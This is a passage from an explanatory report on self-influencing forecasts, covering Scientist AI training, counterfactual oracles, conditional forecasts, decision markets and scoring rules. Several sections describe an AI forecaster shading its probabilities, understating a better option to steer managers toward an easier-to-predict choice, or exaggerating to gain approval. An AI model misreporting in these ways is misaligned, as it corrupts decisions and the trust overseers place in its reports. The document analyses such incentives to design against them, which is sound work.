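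Yoshua Bengio and the research organisation LawZero have made the most developed attempt to answer both groups. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, they suggested it could make predictions about an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence.

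A year later, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argued formally that such a system would be safe. Their predictor does account for the effects its forecasts would have. The safeguard is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing that follows from releasing a prediction affects how the model is updated or selected.

This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes the forecasts influenced, choosing between versions by their accuracy after release, and basing rewards on consequences the developer only predicts or hopes for. The model may still learn to predict what its forecasts will cause. If the developer later observes those effects, they can become ordinary data for a new training run, but they can't affect the current one.

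Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Training must behave the same way if the labels are swapped on future events that were equally likely beforehand, such as heads and tails on an untossed coin. Training that favoured models for bringing about heads would behave differently after the swap, so it would fail. The researchers admit that this requirement is strong and hard to confirm by observing a model's answers.

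The symmetry test doesn't catch every unwanted aim. In one of the paper's examples, a number drifts up and down at random, and a predictor that always pulls it back towards zero would pass, because swapping up and down doesn't change that behaviour. Making launches more predictable may be a similar case, since the Brier score rewards near-certain failure as much as near-certain success. The plain rule against selecting on consequences would still forbid training a forecaster for that aim.

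The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Here "dangerous" means that the predictor's forecasts, even after a safety check has withheld some of them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. The theorem states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If untrained, randomly generated predictors were sorted into groups with similar losses, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

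The conclusion is only as strong as the argument that *C* and *R* are small, and Bengio and colleagues can't calculate either number for a real system. They argue that *R* is tiny because a serious harm would require many mistaken safety judgements that fit together. In one illustration, a chatbot does severe harm to 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 of its messages to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and if a hidden goal produced all the errors together, that figure wouldn't apply. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be modest because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards the harm.

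This bound would do little for the company with the product launch, because reporting 67.5% instead of 60% doesn't require thousands of coordinated errors. The training rule protects the company by removing the reward for shading. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, the effects of several predictors on one another, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. And it assumes a predictor that doesn't start from an existing language model, so a developer who fine-tunes one can't assume the conclusion applies.

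When several forecasts would each prove correct, the software around the predictor chooses between them, rather than the predictor itself, and Bengio and colleagues require that software to follow explicit rules that people can audit. In the bank-run example, the software could query the predictor for the probability of a collapse after each correct forecast and release the 10% forecast instead of the 90% one. But someone has to write that rule, and the requirement would equally allow a rule based on how closely a forecast matches the outcome it leads to. That rule couldn't separate 10% from 90%, since both match exactly.

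If no forecast would prove correct, releasing the one that comes closest can lead to a worse decision. In the earlier hospital example, only a forecast above 70% brings the extra care that cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%. A forecast of 70% would miss by 20 points and one of 71% by 51, so the software would report 70% and the patients would not get the extra care.

The safety check might not prevent this. It compares the risk after releasing a forecast with the risk after withholding it. If the staff give no extra care when they receive no forecast, the risk is 90% either way, and the check finds no added harm. Bengio and colleagues designed the check for situations where withholding a forecast is the cautious choice, and they note that other situations need a separate analysis.

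## Choosing the question to ask

A company can sometimes remove an AI's reason to shade by asking it something else. The obvious question, whether the launch will succeed, makes the AI account for what the managers will do once they have read the answer. Three other questions avoid this, each at a cost:

| Question | Example | When to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | Will the launch succeed? | Readers have little influence on the outcome, or want to prepare for it and not change it |
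| Forecast of something the decision can't affect | What will the product's main raw material cost next month? | The answer contains most of what the managers need |
| Forecast of what would happen if nobody read it | Would the launch succeed if the managers never saw the answer? | The managers want to know where things are heading before they step in |
| Conditional forecast | What is the chance of success with a spring launch, and with an autumn launch? | The managers are choosing between a few options, and the forecast affects the outcome only through their choice |

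### Facts the decision can't change

A plain forecast suits a shop deciding how many units to stock, because the shop needs a figure that accounts for the managers' reactions. A plain forecast is also acceptable when the influence slope is small. At a slope of 0.1, the forecast is within five points of the truth, by the limit given earlier for the Brier score. But a plain forecast is a poor guide to whether the managers should step in, because an honest one already accounts for their response to it.

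Managers who intend to act on a forecast can ask about something their decision won't affect. Boeken and colleagues point to a study by Bracher and colleagues (2021), who collected Covid-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland over short horizons, when new public-health measures would have little time to change the numbers. But short horizons give less warning. A government would rather have a forecast for next month than for next week, but if distancing rules take two weeks to affect case counts, only the forecast for next week is safe from the government's reaction to it.

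The managers must also work out what the price of a raw material implies for the launch, and they may do this worse than the AI would. Changing the question also doesn't remove any stake the forecaster has in the launch, since a forecaster who wanted it cancelled could still exaggerate the price.

Some questions are safe to ask even though the answer affects the outcome. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider asking which of several options will do best, and require only that the best option be the same whether or not the AI answers. Suppose three products would sell 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 units with no forecast. If naming a product as the likely best-seller adds 10,000 to its sales, the leader stays ahead whichever product the AI names. If it adds 50,000, the AI could name either the leader or the runner-up and be correct, because the runner-up would sell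 110,000 if named. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the AI can make an unlikely result likely by predicting it.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed the counterfactual oracle, an AI that predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. As in the training method described earlier, a random device hides a small share of the answers. No person ever reads these hidden answers, but an automatic system scores them after the outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy. The AI gets no reward for answers that people see, however accurate they are.

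The reward is therefore

*I* × *S*,

where *S* is a proper score and *I* is 1 for a hidden answer and 0 otherwise. The AI can earn something only if its answer stays hidden, so it does best by answering as if that will happen. A hidden answer can't influence the launch, and a proper score then rewards an honest one. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) puts the point in terms of cause and effect: what happens in the world where people read the answer has no effect on the reward, so the AI gains nothing by influencing that world.

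The launch's true chance of success is 42% plus 0.3 times the forecast. If managers who see no forecast spend as much as they would after a forecast of 40%, the launch has a 54% chance without a forecast, and the AI would report 54%. Managers who read this would spend more, raising the true chance to 58.2%. The AI's answer is honest, but it is about four points too low for anyone who wants to know the launch's chance after managers have read the forecast.

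More training doesn't remove that error. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when no forecast was published. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that stayed hidden, and its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company that would have made 6 on its own, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The only accurate published forecast would have been 10.5.

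When people want a warning, though, they need to know what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks an AI about future risks hopes to use the prediction to keep it from coming true. In the earlier hospital example, no plain forecast could be correct. If the staff give no extra care when they see no forecast, a counterfactual oracle would report the 90% risk of death without extra care. The patients would then get that care, which cuts the risk to 20%.

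If the hospital hid 1% of the answers, 1,000 such patients would give it about 10 scored forecasts. But those 10 patients would go without extra care, and about nine of them would die instead of two. A company with 1,000 launches would also get about 10 scored forecasts, which is too few to learn much from. Chance alone would typically shift their average Brier loss by about 0.03, while being ten percentage points off would add only 0.01. Hiding more answers would provide more scores but leave more launches without a forecast.

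A low hiding rate also shrinks the expected penalty for misreporting relative to any stake the forecaster has. The product manager who wanted a bigger budget faced an expected penalty of 0.0025 for reporting 60% instead of 55%. If the company scores only one answer in 100, that penalty falls to 0.000025 unless the company multiplies the score by 100.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that the automatic system be able to judge the outcome and that the AI be unable to manipulate it. An AI that predicts whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the prediction is hidden. People also must not ask a second AI the same question after the first answer has been hidden, because the first AI might expect this and predict a world in which they had read the second AI's answer.

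*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that hides no real answers. The AI instead plans its answer using a model of a world in which answers are sometimes hidden. That would spare the hospital's patients, but the hospital would have no hidden cases of its own to check the AI's model against.

### A forecast for each action

An unread forecast gives the chance of an outcome if nobody sees the forecast. Managers can use it to learn that a launch is in trouble, but not which remedy would work. For that they need a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of the outcome for each action they might take. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes conditional forecasts of temperature, one for each scenario of future greenhouse gas emissions.

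In the earlier epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues, every plain forecast is wrong, because a high one prevents the surge and a low one allows it. But a forecaster can instead report a 100% chance of a surge without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The government compares the two figures, imposes distancing, and prevents the surge. Both figures are correct, although nobody will observe what would have happened without distancing.

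Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant because, once we know which action the government took, the chance of a surge is the same whatever the forecaster reported. Their theorem applies when we know which things affect which, but not how strongly or in what way. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist if and only if the action accounts for every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome.

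A forecast can also affect the outcome through publicity. For example, newspapers might print the forecast chance of a surge without distancing. If it is above 50%, frightened people stay at home voluntarily, and the chance of a surge without distancing falls to 30%. If it is 50% or lower, they go out as usual and the chance is 90%. Every figure the forecaster could give for "no distancing" is then wrong, just as every plain forecast was. The proof of the theorem uses an extreme case, in which the forecast's extra influence produces a particular result only when the forecast hasn't predicted it. A gentler public response could still leave a fixed point, but wouldn't guarantee one.

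The government could ask for a separate figure for each combination of distancing rules and public behaviour. It could also keep the forecast private until it had decided. A company has the same options. In the earlier launch example, the managers' advertising accounted for 0.3 of the slope of 0.5. A separate forecast for each advertising budget would remove that part, but the other 0.2 would remain unless the company kept the forecasts from outsiders. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

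### Talking down the better option

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the AI may do better by reporting something else. The company can take only one action, so it can score only one of the forecasts. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed where this leads, with an example that Hudson retells. In terms of the launch, suppose the product has a 50% chance of success if it comes out in spring and a 25% chance if it comes out in autumn. The managers choose the season with the higher forecast, and the AI receives the logarithmic score, where a number closer to zero is better:

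| Forecast for spring | Forecast for autumn | Managers choose | True chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | Spring | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | Autumn | 25% | −0.562 |

An autumn launch will probably fail, which makes it easier to predict than a spring launch. The AI gets the managers to choose autumn by reporting 20% for spring. Nobody will score the false figure because there will be no spring launch. The figure for autumn is accurate, so a manager who compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong, even though the company had halved its chance of success.

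The Brier score rewards the same lie, with an expected loss of 0.19 instead of 0.25. Othman and Sandholm proved more generally that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead a single forecaster to reveal the best action. A company could avoid this problem by rewarding the forecaster according to results, which requires the company to put a value on each outcome, or by having several forecasters compete for a fixed total score.

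With two options and either of these scores, lying gets the AI a better score when the two chances of success add up to less than 100%, because the worse option's outcome is then easier to predict. The emergency team in the earlier example raised a launch's chance of success from 40% to 80%, so an honest AI would get the best score. In the hospital, a patient's chance of survival is 80% with extra care and 10% without it, so a lying AI would score better. As Hudson points out, the AI does best by reporting a 90% risk of death without the care and an even higher risk with it, which makes the care look useless. A company choosing between options that will each probably fail, such as a 30% chance and a 5% chance of success, always faces this problem.

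Traders can have a different reason to mislead. In a decision market, they bet on the result of each option, and the organiser refunds bets on options that aren't chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader believes that solar's chance is only 33% and that wind's is 40%.

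If she corrects the solar price, the company will choose wind and refund the solar bets, so she will earn nothing for the correction. If she also pretends that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, and she can expect a reward for having known how bad solar was.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

In 2011 Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, showed that a decision maker can make honesty pay by leaving part of the decision to chance. Suppose the managers choose the season with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other season 10% of the time. Here is what the AI can expect from each report:

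| How the managers decide and score | Honest report (spring 50%) | False report (spring 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the higher forecast | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| Choose it 90% of the time | −0.680 | −0.598 |
| Choose it 90% of the time, and divide the score by the chance of the action taken | −1.255 | −1.479 |

If the managers only randomise, the AI still gains by steering them to choose autumn most of the time, as the middle row shows. Dividing the score by the probability of the season chosen removes that gain. The less favoured season comes up only a tenth of the time, but its score then counts ten times as much. On average, both forecasts carry the same weight whichever season the managers prefer, so the AI can improve its score only by making each forecast accurate.

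This works only if every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose two forecasters agree about autumn but disagree about spring, and the managers will never launch in spring. Both forecasters would expect the same average payment for any given pair of autumn and spring forecasts, because they agree about the only launch that can happen. So no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report what they believe about spring.

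The chance can be small, but small chances make the payments large. The score for an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100, and the amount the company might owe grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues give a formula for a decision maker with a fixed budget. If the company could owe at most $1,000 for a forecast before dividing by the chance, and has $50,000 to spend, every action needs at least a 2% chance. With five options, the favourite could then have at most a 92% chance.

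Decision makers resist this because it commits them to sometimes doing what they think is wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants to hire the faster of two software developers but must be willing to sometimes hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". A forecaster who expects the manager to break this commitment has the old incentive again. In the hospital, randomly withholding extra care from 10% of patients to get honest forecasts about the rest would kill seven more of every 100 patients who would otherwise have received it.

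Hudson adds that people may not know their exact probability of taking each action, which they would need for the division. An AI that learns from scores would also need an enormous amount of data if some actions were very rare. In a 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues describe an alternative in which the decision maker asks a single expert to recommend an action instead of predicting the effect of each. This removes the need for randomness, but it requires a different kind of payment, and the decision maker learns less about the options the expert rejected.

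Randomising is easier to accept when decisions are small and frequent, such as which advertisement to show in which town. It also improves the training data. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round of retraining with enough data can produce correct conditional forecasts if every action always has some chance of being chosen and the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. The company then wouldn't have to retrain repeatedly as the forecasts moved towards a fixed point.

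### Causes and correlations

Honest conditional forecasts can also mislead managers. Suppose half of a company's products did well in private tests and half did badly, and the managers know which but the AI doesn't. With a large budget, a good product succeeds 80% of the time and a bad one 30%. A small budget lowers each figure by five points. If the managers give large budgets to the good products and small budgets to the bad ones, the AI will correctly forecast an 80% chance of success with a large budget and 25% with a small one. These forecasts differ by 55 points, although a large budget raises any given product's chance of success by only five.

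The theorem above avoids this problem by assuming that nothing hidden affects both the action and the outcome. A long argument over whether decision markets can avoid it intensified in 2025. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999, and later a form of government based on them, which he called futarchy. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts his classic example, in which traders bet on whether a company's share price would rise if it dismissed its chief executive. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued in 2015 that markets like this don't estimate the effect of the decision.

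The blogger Dynomight renewed the criticism in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in June 2025. Suppose there are rumours that the chair of Tesla's board hates Elon Musk, the chief executive, and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, traders would believe the rumours and expect her to harm the company in other ways. They would therefore bet that the share price would be low if Musk were fired, even if they thought that a new chief executive would do a better job.

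Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. Dynomight imagined a market that chooses between two coins. One is an ordinary coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The other is a trick coin that lands the same way every time, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 on each of its contracts if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. In one version, there is the same small chance each day that the market closes immediately and that the truth about the trick coin comes out.

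A contract on the trick coin is then worth about 74 cents, because traders get their money back if they learn in time that it always lands tails. If the market closes before they learn which way it lands, the organiser flips the trick coin, even though it is one percentage point less likely to land heads than the ordinary coin. The mistake can be much larger. If the trick coin had only a 45% chance of landing heads, its contract would still be worth about 62 cents, more than the contract on the ordinary coin.

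Bolton Bailey ran a simpler version with real traders, in which the truth was certain to come out a day before the market closed. Before it did, traders priced the trick coin far above the ordinary one, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close.

Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can fix this if the organiser refunds all bets whenever the price ends up too low. Two traders could disagree about what would happen in the refunded cases and still expect the same payout from every bet. Chen and colleagues have to give every action some chance of being chosen for the same reason.

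In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the prices in the coin examples are badly biased, but argued that organisers can avoid the conditions that cause this. The bias arises when someone decides using information that came out after traders set the price. Hanson's remedy is to let insiders trade and to announce the decision just before making it. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, organisers can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

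One commenter on Dynomight's post offered a narrower defense of the markets. Traders may overpay for an option that looks unlikely to win because they expect a refund, but once their own bids might make it win, they have to consider whether it is any good. If that is right, the market may still choose the best option even though the prices of the others are unreliable. The trick coin with the random closing date is a counterexample, because traders there still hope to learn the truth before the close.

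In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests that an organisation should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. Skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. Random rejections would improve the estimates of what happens without a proposal, but Hanson concedes that the estimates of what happens with it could still be biased.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and argues that a market can create the correlation by itself. Suppose someone proposes building a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. If traders believe a market would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of prosperity. They will then pay more for contracts that assume approval, and the market may approve the bull even though everyone knows it would waste money. Deciding 5% of cases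 by coin toss would weaken that correlation by only 5%.

A stronger remedy is to settle only the bets on decisions made at random and refund the rest. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* defends this approach. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence of.) A coin toss reveals nothing about the economy, so the prices should reflect what the decision causes. The discussion of the idea raised doubts about cases like Newcomb's paradox, the two-box puzzle described earlier.

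Manipulation is a more practical worry. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, officials make 1% of decisions at random and otherwise follow the higher price about 80% of the time. A bad contractor that bids up its own price loses money only in the rare cases when the market settles against it. It could risk almost 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to profit.

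There is little evidence from real organisations. Ford ran markets on whether customers would like a new car feature, conditional on the company testing it, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the low and middling prices were far too optimistic. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that traders saw a decision to test a feature as a sign that the feature was good. But some of the features were never shown to customers, and Ford may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them at zero, so the apparent optimism may be partly an artefact of the records.

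A company with one AI forecaster can meet Hanson's conditions more easily than a market can. It can give the AI all the information the managers have, ask for the forecasts just before the decision, and follow a fixed rule. The decision then gives the AI no new information, which also removes the problem with the bronze bull. If the managers keep a veto and use it when they have private doubts, the correlation returns.

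The company could also ask the AI what would happen if a coin toss set the budget, but it could properly score that answer only on launches where a coin toss actually set the budget. If the fixed rule is always to choose the higher forecast, the AI again has a reason to understate the spring launch's prospects.

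## Setting the score and the approval threshold for one forecaster

Choosing the question carefully doesn't remove every incentive to misreport a forecast. A product manager who wants a bigger budget can exaggerate any forecast that decides it, and an AI that influences a launch may score better by misreporting the launch's chances. To reduce these incentives, a company with only one forecaster can change how it scores forecasts or how high a forecast must be before it acts. Each change requires the company to have certain information, such as how much the manager values the budget.

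### Deducting what the forecaster gains

Proofs that a score makes honest reporting a forecaster's best strategy usually assume that the forecaster has no other incentives. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) makes this assumption for AI agents.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) deals with one of those other incentives. A mayor must choose between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and she asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she books it. With an ordinary proper score, he may still do better by exaggerating the chance of rain.

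Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which pays the forecaster

proper score − forecaster's gain from the decision.

The forecaster also receives the gain, which cancels the deduction, so his total is just the proper score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honest forecasting the best strategy here has this form.

The rule would also work on the product manager. Suppose the company gives extra money to launches with a forecast of 60% or more, and the manager values that money as much as a 0.04 reduction in Brier loss. The money doesn't change a launch's chance of success, and every launch goes ahead and has its forecast scored with or without it. A manager who believes that a launch has a 45% chance can report 60%, which adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected loss but brings in money worth 0.04. If the company adds 0.04 to the manager's loss whenever it grants the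 money, reporting 60% leaves the manager 0.0225 worse off on average.

The company can keep its threshold secret, as long as it promises to deduct the gain from whichever decision it makes. Without the deduction, secrecy would weaken the incentive but not remove it, because the manager could still guess where the threshold is.

A forecaster who expects a deduction may prefer not to give a forecast. The company can add a flat payment to prevent this, but the payment may have to be as large as the biggest difference the decision could make to the forecaster. Boutilier therefore recommends using experts who have little at stake, who want what the decision maker wants, or whose employer can require them to give a forecast.

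The company will often know the gain only roughly. Suppose it can place each possible gain within a range of width δ. If the figure it deducts for each gain can be anywhere in that gain's range, the forecaster can benefit by at most 2δ from misreporting. If the company always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle, the limit is δ.

Even a small error in the deduction can allow a large exaggeration, because the Brier penalty for a small lie is tiny. If the company deducts 0.03 when the money is worth 0.04, the remaining 0.01 offsets the penalty for a lie of ten percentage points. Managers who believe the chance is from 50% to 60% will then report 60%. To limit the lies to five points, the company would have to know the gain to within 0.0025.

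These lies do limited damage, though, because they change decisions only near the threshold. If the company breaks even on the extra money at 60%, it loses little by funding a launch with a 55% chance. Boutilier suggests making the score harshest around the thresholds, where a lie can change the decision.

Deductions suit a trader whose position the company can see. Someone who has sold 10,000 borrowed shares gains $20,000 if a cancellation lowers the price by $2, so the company knows how much to deduct. An AI's stake is harder to measure. If its instructions promise a commission on approved launches, the company should have the commission removed rather than try to offset it. If the model acquired a preference for approval in training, nobody knows how much to deduct, and the amount may change when the developer retrains the model.

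The deduction may also have no effect, because a score the company awards after deployment changes a model only if someone uses it to retrain the model or to choose between versions. Using live results this way can reward a model for shading its forecasts to improve its accuracy, as described earlier.

### Raising the threshold

Lovén and Tarkoma change the threshold and keep the forecaster's stake the same. One of their applications is an AI agent that reports how likely an action is to succeed and may act without human review if that probability is high enough. Their calculation also applies to the product manager.

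Suppose the company wants to fund launches with a chance of at least 60%, and the money is still worth 0.04 to the manager. A 20-point exaggeration costs 0.2², or 0.04, so managers will exaggerate by up to 20 points to get the money. If the threshold is 60%, everyone who believes the chance is 40% or more will report at least 60% and get funded. If the threshold is 80%, only managers who believe the chance is 60% or more will find it worth reporting 80%, and these are exactly the launches that the company wants to fund:

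| Manager's belief | Report if the threshold is 60% | Report if the threshold is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30%, not funded | 30%, not funded |
| 45% | 60%, funded | 45%, not funded |
| 65% | 65%, funded | 80%, funded |
| 75% | 75%, funded | 80%, funded |
| 90% | 90%, funded | 90%, funded |

For the Brier score, the right threshold is

break-even probability + √prize,

where the prize is what approval is worth to the forecaster, measured in score. For other scores, it is the report at which exaggerating from the break-even probability costs exactly as much as the prize is worth. With the logarithmic score and a prize of 0.04 on that score's scale, the threshold would be about 73%.

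The company can set the threshold without knowing how many of its launches are good. This makes the threshold easier to set than the reserve price in an auction, which depends on how much bidders are likely to value the item.

If the prize is too large, no threshold works. A manager who believes the chance is 60% can exaggerate by at most 40 points, which lowers their expected score by 0.16. If the prize were worth 0.25, a manager who believed the chance was 50% would be willing to report 100%, so even a threshold of 100% would let through every launch the manager gave at least a 50% chance.

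The company could fund only launches with a report of 100%, and only 64% of the time. That would cut the expected prize to 0.16 and keep out launches with less than a 60% chance of success, but more than a third of the good launches would go unfunded. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because its penalty has no upper limit, so a suitable threshold always exists.

Lovén and Tarkoma argue more broadly that the decision maker's own best rule creates the distortion. Suppose the company dropped its threshold and funded each launch with a probability equal to its forecast. Nearly every manager would then exaggerate by two percentage points, and the company could recover the honest forecasts by subtracting two. But it would fund about a third of the launches that had a 30% chance of success.

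To fund every launch above 60% and none below, the company can't let the chance of funding rise in a straight line with the report. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any rule that funds launches this way gives some managers a reason to exaggerate. The company can get either the right decisions or honest reports, but not both, unless it can also charge managers for approval. Charging them exactly what approval is worth, as Boutilier's rule does, would make the reports honest but wouldn't improve the funding decisions.

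The harm from this exaggeration depends on who else uses the reports. With a threshold of 80%, managers report 80% for every launch they actually put between 60% and 80%. That does no harm if the company uses the number only to decide on funding. But if the factory also plans production from that number, it will make too many units of most of these products.

The company must also score the launches it doesn't fund. If it scored only the funded ones, managers could avoid any Brier loss by reporting a low probability of success. Only managers at least 96% sure of success would then find the funding worth the expected loss. The same problem could arise with an AI agent that asks for permission to act, because a refusal may leave no outcome to score.

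With an AI, a higher threshold is easier to apply than a deduction, since the company doesn't have to pay the AI anything. But the company must know how the AI weighs approval against accuracy, and Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that this depends on its training. If the prize were really 0.09, a threshold of 80% would lead the company to approve launches with a 50% chance. If it were 0.01, the company would reject launches with a chance between 60% and 70%. A model that no longer responded to the accuracy score after deployment could clear any threshold.

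An honest AI would do worst under this rule. It would accurately report a launch's chances as 65% or 75%, and the company would refuse to fund it. So the company shouldn't raise the threshold without evidence that the AI exaggerates, and by how much.

It could look for that evidence by giving the AI test cases with known chances and a threshold of 60%. If the AI exaggerated only when the chance was 40% or more, the prize would be about 0.04. The estimate would apply only to that version of the model, and only if it behaved in use as it did in the tests. The cut-off might not be sharp, since the language model in the delegation game described earlier exaggerated less consistently than the theory predicted.

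If the developer can make accuracy count for more in training, the company can use a lower approval threshold. Making it count four times as much would reduce the prize to 0.01 and the threshold to 70%. But an AI that can influence the launch would then have more reason to make the result predictable, so fixing that incentive requires a different change.

### Tuning the score to the influence slope

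For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a score that keeps the best report as close to the truth as the designer wants. Their limit on the forecaster's error is the influence slope times *g*(*p*)/*g*′(*p*), where *g*(*p*) measures the incentive to influence the outcome and *g*′(*p*) measures the penalty for small errors. To keep the error small, the penalty has to be large compared with the incentive at every probability.

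An exponential score does this. If *g*(*p*) is exp(*Kp*), where exp is the exponential function and *K* is a number the designer chooses, then *g*′(*p*) is always *K* times as large as *g*(*p*). The error is therefore at most

influence slope / *K*.

In the launch example with a slope of 0.3, setting *K* to 30 limits the error to one percentage point. The best report is then 61.4%, which leads to a true chance of 60.4%. Under the Brier score, the best report was 67.5%, more than five points too high.

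The designer needs an upper limit on the slope, but doesn't need to know exactly how people will respond to each forecast. If the slope could be as high as 0.6, doubling *K* would preserve the one-point guarantee.

The drawback is that accuracy affects the score far more at some probabilities than at others. With *K* at 30, the penalty for a five-point error is about 20 times as large near 60% as near 50%, and about three million times as large near 80% as near 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI trained on such a score might also forecast much less accurately where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with a similar guarantee has this problem, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the guarantee gets tighter.

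When several forecasts would be honest, the exponential score also gives the forecaster a strong preference among them. It always rewards the forecaster more if the event happens, so in the bank-run example it would favour the 90% forecast over the 10% one. A designer who knows that a bank run is bad could use the mirror image of the score, which would favour 10%, but would have to make a similar judgement for every question.

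Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an error as small as the designer wants. A yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down, and an exponential score makes the penalty large compared with the incentive all along that line. But suppose the launch could be a flop, a modest success or a hit. The forecast can then move in many directions, for example by shifting probability from "flop" to "hit" while leaving "modest success" alone. For small slopes, the best possible guarantee allows an error roughly proportional to the slope.

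One advantage of this repair for AI is that the designer can measure the slope by studying the people who read the forecasts, without knowing the model's preferences. The repair still assumes that the model tries to maximise the score. Where possible, training on questions that resolved long ago is simpler, and it removes the reward for shading without making accuracy matter so unevenly.

### Scoring only the forecaster's error

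An influential forecaster shades its forecast because the Brier loss combines how uncertain the event is with how wrong the forecast is. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the second, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the launch more predictable.

To do this, the company has to estimate the true chance of success, which it can't do from a single launch. Suppose it has *n* launches with the same forecast *p* and the same true chance, and a share *m* of them succeed. Boeken and colleagues estimate the squared error as

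(*m* − *p*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1).

The first term is the squared gap between the success rate and the forecast. Some of that gap is due to chance, and the second term removes this part on average. Two launches are enough for the formula to work. Here are the results for the launch with a slope of 0.3, where the honest report is 60% and the best report under the Brier score is 67.5%:

| Result of two launches | Estimated error if the report is 60% | Estimated error if the report is 67.5% |
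|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.16 | 0.106 |
| One succeeds | −0.24 | −0.219 |
| Both fail | 0.36 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0 | 0.0028 |

The averages account for how each report affects the true chance, which is 60% after the honest report and 62.25% after the shaded one. The honest report now has the better average.

Boeken and colleagues prove that honest forecasting gets the best average score with any group of two or more cases, as long as an honest forecast exists. But scores from small groups are very noisy. With two launches, chance typically shifts the estimate by about 0.24, far more than the 0.0028 penalty for shading. With 100 launches, it shifts an honest forecaster's estimate by only about 0.003.

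The launches in a group must also have the same chance of success. Suppose one has an 80% chance and the other 40%, and the AI reports 60% for both. Its estimated error would average −0.04, which is better than the zero an honest forecaster can expect on launches with equal chances. If the company groups launches by their forecasts, the AI can therefore gain by giving the same forecast to launches that it knows have different chances. The company should decide which launches are comparable before it sees the forecasts.

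This method works better for hospitals and lenders, which see many similar cases, than for a newspaper forecasting whether one particular bank will fail. Even with enough cases, it wouldn't help anyone choose among the three honest forecasts in the bank-run example, since all three have zero error.

Scoring only the error has a similar weakness when a company chooses between actions. In the earlier example, an AI understated the spring launch's chances so that the company would choose autumn, when failure was easier to predict. Scoring only the error would remove its reason to do this. But it wouldn't penalize the lie either, because the AI's forecast for autumn was accurate and nobody would score the one for spring.

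The company can use this method without knowing the influence slope or the AI's stake in the launch decision. It can also use the method after deployment to compare vendors or versions of a model, since choosing the one with the smallest estimated error doesn't favour vendors or versions that make launches more predictable. But the method doesn't offset a stake, because a forecaster with a stake in approval receives the same average penalty for exaggerating as under the Brier score.

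### Paying for good results

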